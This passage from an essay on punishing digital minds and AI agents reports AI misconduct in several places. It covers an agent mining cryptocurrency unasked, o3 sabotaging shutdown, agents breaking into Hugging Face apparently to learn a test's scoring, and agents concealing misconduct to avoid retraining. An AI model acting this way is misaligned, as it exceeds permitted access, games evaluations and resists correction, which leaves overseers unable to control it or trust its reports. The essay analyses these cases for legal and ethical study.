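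The usual reply, which Douglas finds in the Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg and several others, is that pressure doesn't invalidate consent. A patient who will die without surgery is under more pressure than Victor, and surgeons rightly accept her consent. Ryberg's 2019 book *Neurointerventions, Crime, and Punishment* returns to whether the state may offer shorter sentences in exchange for treatment.

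The patient's case differs in one respect, because the surgeon didn't cause her illness, whereas the state decides how long Victor's sentence will be. The main question seems to be whether he would have received eight years if the edit had never existed. If so, the offer only adds an option. But if prosecutors ask for twenty years because they know that people facing twenty years will agree to almost anything, they are using the sentence as a threat. Uploads are especially vulnerable to this, because a state could threaten them with a thousand subjective years at the cost of running a computer for a day.

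Douglas's second answer to the critics is that if the state may impose the edit without consent, it doesn't matter whether consent under threat of prison is valid. He still allows that offering a choice may be better than imposing either prison or a drug, and a choice does leave the offender more control over his life.

Even if the offer is fair, there are problems with what Victor can understand about it. *The various faces of vulnerability* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2023) discusses the common worry that convicted offenders are vulnerable when they receive such offers. If the edit would replace a digital offender's values, he also has to decide whether to become someone who will judge differently, and he can't know what that would be like. Asking him afterwards wouldn't help much, because the technician could have made him grateful. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent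 isn't a reliable safeguard when someone can engineer it.

### Trials, reversals and vetoes

Unlike a doctor, who can't test a drug on her patient's exact double, the technician could make ten copies of Victor, weaken the rage of each by a different amount, and use whichever setting worked best. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in all its copies. If a court developed an edit for Victor by testing it on copies, anyone who stole the edit would have a tool that worked on all of them.

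Trials that went wrong would also harm the copies. Each copy would be conscious, remember the attack and have expected to remain himself. If one setting made a copy weep all day, his misery would be as real as Victor's would be.

Since the technician made the copies after the crime, one could argue that they are as guilty as Victor and so liable to the same edit. But Douglas's argument concerns what the state may do to an offender to prevent further crime. The ten copies are dangerous only because the state created them, so it can't use that danger to justify experimenting on them. Victor could agree to the trials before the copying, and each copy would then remember agreeing. Yet people who volunteer for medical research may withdraw at any time, and a copy who changed his mind after waking in the laboratory should have the same right.

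When the trials ended, the court would have ten edited Victors besides the original. Deleting them would kill ten people, unless they thought of deletion as forgetting an afternoon, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms might. It would be better to test the edit on a simulation too simple to be conscious, if such a simulation could predict the results well enough.

The technician could also save a copy of Victor before the edit, in case the court later wanted to reverse it. This would matter most if he turned out to be innocent. A government can't give a wrongly convicted human back the three years he spent in prison, but the technician could give Victor back his temper and his boxing. Loading the old copy would erase Victor's memories of everything since the edit, so the technician would have to reverse only the edit and leave his new memories alone.

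Victor might refuse, however, because the gentle man he has become may not want his temper back. If the state accepts his refusal, it leaves a wrongful edit in place because of a preference that the edit produced. If it overrides his refusal, it forces a second edit on an innocent man. Bostrom and Shulman warn that new motives can be self-protecting, and they advise against permanent changes that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

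One safeguard they suggest is to have earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. For example, after a year the court would start the saved Victor, show him how the edited Victor had been living, and ask whether he accepted the change. His approval would mean far more than the edited man's gratitude because the edit never touched his judgement.

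This would work well for someone who had chosen to edit himself and wanted protection against a mistake. In a criminal case, the saved Victor is the man who beat a stranger for laughing. He might veto the edit because the new Victor lets insults pass, even though that was its purpose. If his veto were binding, the court could only offer him the edit as an alternative to prison. That may be the right rule for replacing someone's values. For weakening his rage, the court could let him veto only the side effects. He couldn't object to losing the urge to hit people, but he could point out that the edited man never laughs any more or has stopped visiting his brother, which an official who didn't know him might miss.

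A veto would also affect the edited man. Starting the saved Victor creates a second person, and to restore him to Victor's place, the court would have to delete someone who has lived for a year since the edit. That man would probably plead for his life, as anyone in his position would, though the court might suspect that he was pleading because of his new motives. If the court kept both men, the saved Victor would still be as violent as ever.

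The earlier the court consults the saved Victor, the less of the edited Victor's life a veto would erase, but a day is too short to discover that the edited Victor has stopped visiting his brother. The technician could run the edited Victor and a simulated world a thousand times faster, so that he lived nearly three years in one day. The saved Victor would then have plenty of evidence, but his veto would erase those years.

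## AI agents that break the law and can be duplicated and retrained

Unlike the offenders in the cases so far, the AI agents already in use may be neither conscious nor responsible for what they do. An AI agent is a system, usually a language model connected to other software, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as writing code, sending emails or buying things, with little human supervision. Companies routinely copy, stop and retrain these agents. Some agents have done things that could be crimes if a person did them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked to.

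If an agent can't suffer or understand blame, the idea of deserving punishment doesn't apply to it. Retributivists then have no reason to punish it, and the limit that negative retributivists place on excessive punishment doesn't protect it. The only reason to penalise it would be to prevent crime, which depends on whether a penalty can change what agents do and whether a court can find the right agent to penalise.

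### Penalties that agents have no reason to avoid

Fines and prison deter people because almost everyone wants money and freedom. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as bonuses and penalties, will transfer easily to AI. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to.

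A developer could train an agent to value its own bank balance, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. For example, an AI travel agent that valued its own money might book whichever flight paid it the largest commission. Many harms that agents cause also come from incompetence. If a customer service agent misstates a refund policy because it has never handled a similar case, the threat of punishment would not have made it more accurate.

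Krook adds that AI agents have no bodies to lock up and no concept of freedom. He compares them to psychopaths, who feel no guilt and may claim to have learned their lesson and then do the same thing again. If a court bans one instance of an agent, its user can open a new chat window and commit the same crime. Some scholars want every agent to carry a unique ID, but a user whose agent loses its ID could start another with a new ID.

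A platform could instead require each new agent to read about the penalties that earlier agents received there, which Krook considers a possible deterrent. The new agent would then know what happened to the earlier ones, but it would still need a reason to avoid the same penalties.

### Which AI did it

Arbel and colleagues imagine that in 2030 you let an AI assistant improve your slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a cluster of small, cheap models to look at nearby networks. Your smart speaker and an online mapping service help too. Three months later, two FBI agents tell you that your house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the instance that approved the change. It isn't clear which AI is to blame, or even how many were involved.

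Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification links an AI's action to the humans behind it, much as banks must know who owns an account. Thick identification divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so the law can penalise the unit that did wrong.

They explain why the units must be defined by goals with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

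Counting each instance as a separate agent repeats the mistake of separating the second pair of twins. If all seventeen copies are trying to get you a faster connection, deleting one leaves sixteen others and the original still working on it. Counting each model as one agent repeats the mistake of blaming Anna for what Betty did. Arbel and colleagues describe two instances of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They have the same weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, but they may compete for the same travel budget.

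A group with a single goal can include models from several companies. A long-running agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, so courts would have to infer them from behaviour. This can mislead them, because two instances may behave the same way while pursuing different goals.

There is a little evidence about how models treat their copies. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine", rather than itself, be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models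 extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is a lot to infer from changes in wording, since a more dramatic prompt may just produce more dramatic behaviour. But if they are right, threatening to delete one instance would deter these models as little as it deterred the forest thief.

### Corporations that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure that would let courts avoid counting AIs. An algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", would be a legal person like an ordinary company, able to own property, make contracts and appear in court. AIs would run it, and humans would own it, with the owners' identities recorded in a public register.

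Whichever AI held the A-corp's main digital key could spend its money, sign its contracts and issue limited permissions to other AIs. One of the seventeen copies might be allowed to inspect your network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against the register before dealing with an agent. If an AI did something wrong under the A-corp's identity, the law would treat the A-corp as the wrongdoer, and the A-corp couldn't excuse itself by blaming a subordinate.

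A penalty would then reach the AIs behind the A-corp as follows:

1. Almost any goal requires resources, and an AI can't run at all without computing power.
2. The AIs that run an A-corp depend on its property for these resources.
3. If one of them breaks the law, a court takes some of that property.
4. The AIs then have less to spend on their goals, so they have a reason to prevent crimes.
5. For the same reason, the AI with the main key should give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest.

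Suppose an A-corp running a warehouse has $50,000 and spends $500 a day on computing, so it can run for 100 days without further income. If a court orders it to pay $30,000 for damaging a neighbour's goods, it can run for only 40 days. Even an AI that "wants" only a well-stocked warehouse would therefore do better to take care with the neighbour's goods.

This is a good answer to Lemley and Casey, because the AI doesn't need to value money for its own sake. It also partly answers Krook's objection about replaceable identities. A new A-corp would start with no record and no property, so an AI that abandoned its old one would lose whatever the old one owned. The AI might try to move the money out first, but courts can already reverse transfers that people make to cheat their creditors.

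AIs will sometimes share an A-corp with partners they should not have trusted. Arbel and colleagues expect these A-corps to waste their money, run out of computing power and disappear, which would leave mostly A-corps whose members work towards the same goals. They call A-corps "markets for personal identity" because competition would sort AIs into units that the law can deter.

The sorting depends on AIs having goals that last. An agent whose only task is to win an auction this afternoon loses nothing if a court fines its A-corp next year, unless it also aims to help the A-corp later. Another difficulty, which Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, is that human owners might take all the profits and close the A-corp down, leaving the AIs with little to protect. They suggest that owners might let useful AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a sort of salary. But an AI with its own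 budget has interests that can conflict with its owner's, which is the problem Oliver warned about.

### Deterrence without feelings

People avoid fines because losing money upsets them, but Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI could respond to penalties without having feelings. They use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. They define an agent as anything that acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results, even if it is not conscious and its success or failure doesn't feel like anything. They point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change course when the nutrients and toxins around them change. If an AI adjusts its plans when a tool breaks or a server is slow, it can also adjust them when committing a crime would mean losing computing power.

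The reply refutes the claim that only beings with feelings can respond to penalties. But only experiments can settle whether today's agents respond reliably enough. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This is limited evidence, because a model that responds to a penalty it has just read about might still ignore it during a month of unsupervised work.

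In "'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn" (2024), the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor also separate deterrence from blame. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Neither the designer nor the agent is suitable for criminal punishment, so they propose a separate system of deterrence based on Becker's economic theory of crime. They call the agent a *machina economica* because it may weigh penalties more consistently than humans do.

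The A-corp proposal works best for trading agents, which already aim at profit, so a fine counts directly against their goal. An agent that looks after a warehouse or tests software has no such goal, but the A-corp would give it something to lose. Both kinds of agent would weigh the penalty against what they gain by breaking the law. Von Hirsch thought that the threat of punishment should add to the law's moral appeal, but an agent that responds only to the threat would have nothing to restrain it when it expected to escape detection.

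### Holding only people liable

Some legal scholars think the law should deal only with the humans involved. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin of Yale, who sees the main question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AIs cause harm. They reply that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd to punish only the company, because the employee knew what he was planning and could easily have stopped himself. They argue that humans who use AI agents will often be in the company's position, unable to predict or watch everything their agents do.

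Wal-Mart can't edit its employees' minds, though, while a developer can retrain its model and test it thousands of times before release. The case for punishing an employee also rests partly on what he deserves. An AI that can't deserve anything is more like a machine that its maker can redesign, so making the developer pay when an AI breaks the law seems a better solution than making an employer pay when an employee does.

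Under existing law, often no human is guilty when an AI agent breaks the law. Krook considers five scenarios, including one in which a user asks an agent to make money and finds that it has started a pyramid scheme. For each, he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer or anyone the AI hired would be guilty. Only one of the twenty answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and the other nine are no.

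Krook would fill these gaps without punishing AI agents. Users would be liable without proof of fault for risks that are common knowledge, much as British law holds keepers liable when their dangerous animals escape. Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards would also become a crime. Developers would be liable without proof of fault when their agents endanger society as a whole, as chemical companies are when they pollute a river.

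This leaves users whom nobody can identify and people who run openly available models on their own computers. A-corps might help if the law required sellers of computing power to deal only with registered agents, as Arbel and colleagues eventually want. But most of the benefit would come from thin identification, because investigators could use the register to find a human owner.

### The Hugging Face breach

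Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Arbel and colleagues wrote before the breach, as did Nerantzi and Sartor, and Krook doesn't discuss it, so it is this report that applies their accounts to it.

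Thin identification was fairly quick. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so nobody had to trace the agents through a series of unrelated parties. Thick identification is much harder, and each way of doing it would put the penalty on different agents.

| Whom a court might penalise | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
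|---|---|---|
| The instances that took part | About 700 agents | They would normally stop running after the test anyway |
| Every agent in the test | About 1,200 agents | About 500 did not take part |
| The whole model | Every instance, including any at work elsewhere | Most had nothing to do with the breach |
| An A-corp | The AIs that depend on its property | Agents in a test may have no property to lose |
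| OpenAI | The company | The agents may be indifferent to its losses |

On Arbel and colleagues' account, whether the 700 were a single agent depends on their goals, and working together is not enough. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked. If each agent was trying to improve only its own score, then they were separate agents who found it useful to cooperate, as selfish burglars do. If any agent's success would have satisfied all of them, they were closer to the twins who take the blame for each other. The messages would be better evidence of their goals than the number of agents, especially if they showed agents giving up their own chances to help others.

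The 500 or so agents that didn't join are no easier to classify. Some may have had different goals, while others may have shared the goal but lacked the opportunity. A court needs to know what an agent did in order to blame it, and taking part shows that. But deterrence depends on which agents a penalty would influence, and those may not be the ones that took part.

The breach also reveals a gap in the A-corp proposal. Its digital keys identify an agent that wants to buy something or sign a contract, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent without a key. An agent that breaks into a computer system doesn't ask for the owner's agreement, so it has no reason to identify itself. The law would need another rule, such as making an A-corp liable for everything its computers do.

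Even then, a fine might not have deterred these agents. If their goal was a high score, the relevant penalty was to cancel the score, in line with Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that the law should aim at a group's goals. An agent that expected to lose its score for breaking in would have had a reason not to do it, but also a reason to hide the break-in if it did, so the penalty would work only if the testers were likely to notice.

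Holding OpenAI liable avoids most of these problems. The company chose the test, controlled the computers and could change both. Given examples like Alibaba's, it could hardly argue that agents exceeding their instructions were unforeseeable. Krook expects negligence claims to become easier as such risks become common knowledge, and the breach will make it harder for the next developer to claim it couldn't have foreseen them. A fine on the company wouldn't deter the agents directly, but it would give the people who train them a reason to make the next agents safer.

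### Pausing and retraining a model

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The pause was a form of incapacitation, more like grounding a type of aircraft after a crash than punishment in the ordinary sense, because it didn't condemn the models for anything. It burdened OpenAI's business, but the models didn't serve a two-week sentence.

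Retraining is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model's outputs positive or negative rewards and adjusts its weights to make the positively rewarded outputs more common and the negatively rewarded ones less common. A negative reward is a number used to calculate this adjustment, though the term sounds like punishment. An instance that broke into a computer system has usually stopped running before the developer retrains the model, so the change affects later instances instead.

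Retraining might count as rehabilitation if later instances no longer "want" to offend, in the behavioural sense of the word. But rehabilitation, unlike repair, also assumes that there is an offender to answer for the act. One test of which is happening is whether the same treatment would be acceptable before any crime. A mechanic should fix a car's brakes before it hits someone, but Morris objected to a society that treats people for crimes they have not yet committed. In practice, developers treat retraining as repair, since they routinely retrain models before release and hardly anyone complains that the models are innocent.

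That seems right if the models aren't conscious. If they are, retraining a whole model after the breach would change future instances of a mind because some past instances broke the law, and would raise the same questions about consent that arose for Victor.

Retraining can also fail in a way that repairing a machine does not, because the model may learn the wrong lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may conclude that it should use the bedroom instead. Similarly, a model that OpenAI retrained after July might learn to avoid Hugging Face, or to avoid getting caught, without becoming any less likely to break into other systems.

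An agent may try to prevent retraining if it can foresee that its goals would change, because it would then stop pursuing its present ones. Arbel and colleagues call this goal preservation. It can make retraining work as a threat even when nobody intends it as a punishment. The agent might respond by behaving well, but it might also conceal what it has done. Developers who rely on retraining therefore need good ways to detect misconduct, because otherwise they may retrain only the agents that hide it badly.

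### The public's wish to punish AI

In *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots* (2020), Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,315 online users about AI programs and robots that cause harm. Participants generally didn't attribute mental states to these systems, but they still held them responsible. They also thought the systems should be punished, even though they doubted that punishment would deter anyone or count as retribution. Lima and colleagues call this mismatch the punishment gap.

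The survey predates ChatGPT, and people who now work with AI agents every day might answer differently. But wanting to punish something without believing it has a mind can make sense. Participants may have wanted someone to declare publicly that the harm was wrong, which censure theorists see as part of the purpose of punishment. A court could do that by condemning the developer, who can understand the criticism and respond to it.

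Participants were also unwilling to let AI systems own assets. This would rule out the A-corp, which is supposed to make penalties effective by giving AIs property that a court can take away. A government that wanted to satisfy the public might instead settle for deleting the offending agents. After a breach like the one in July, a company could delete 700 agents at almost no cost, and might be glad to if the announcement drew attention away from its own part in the breach.
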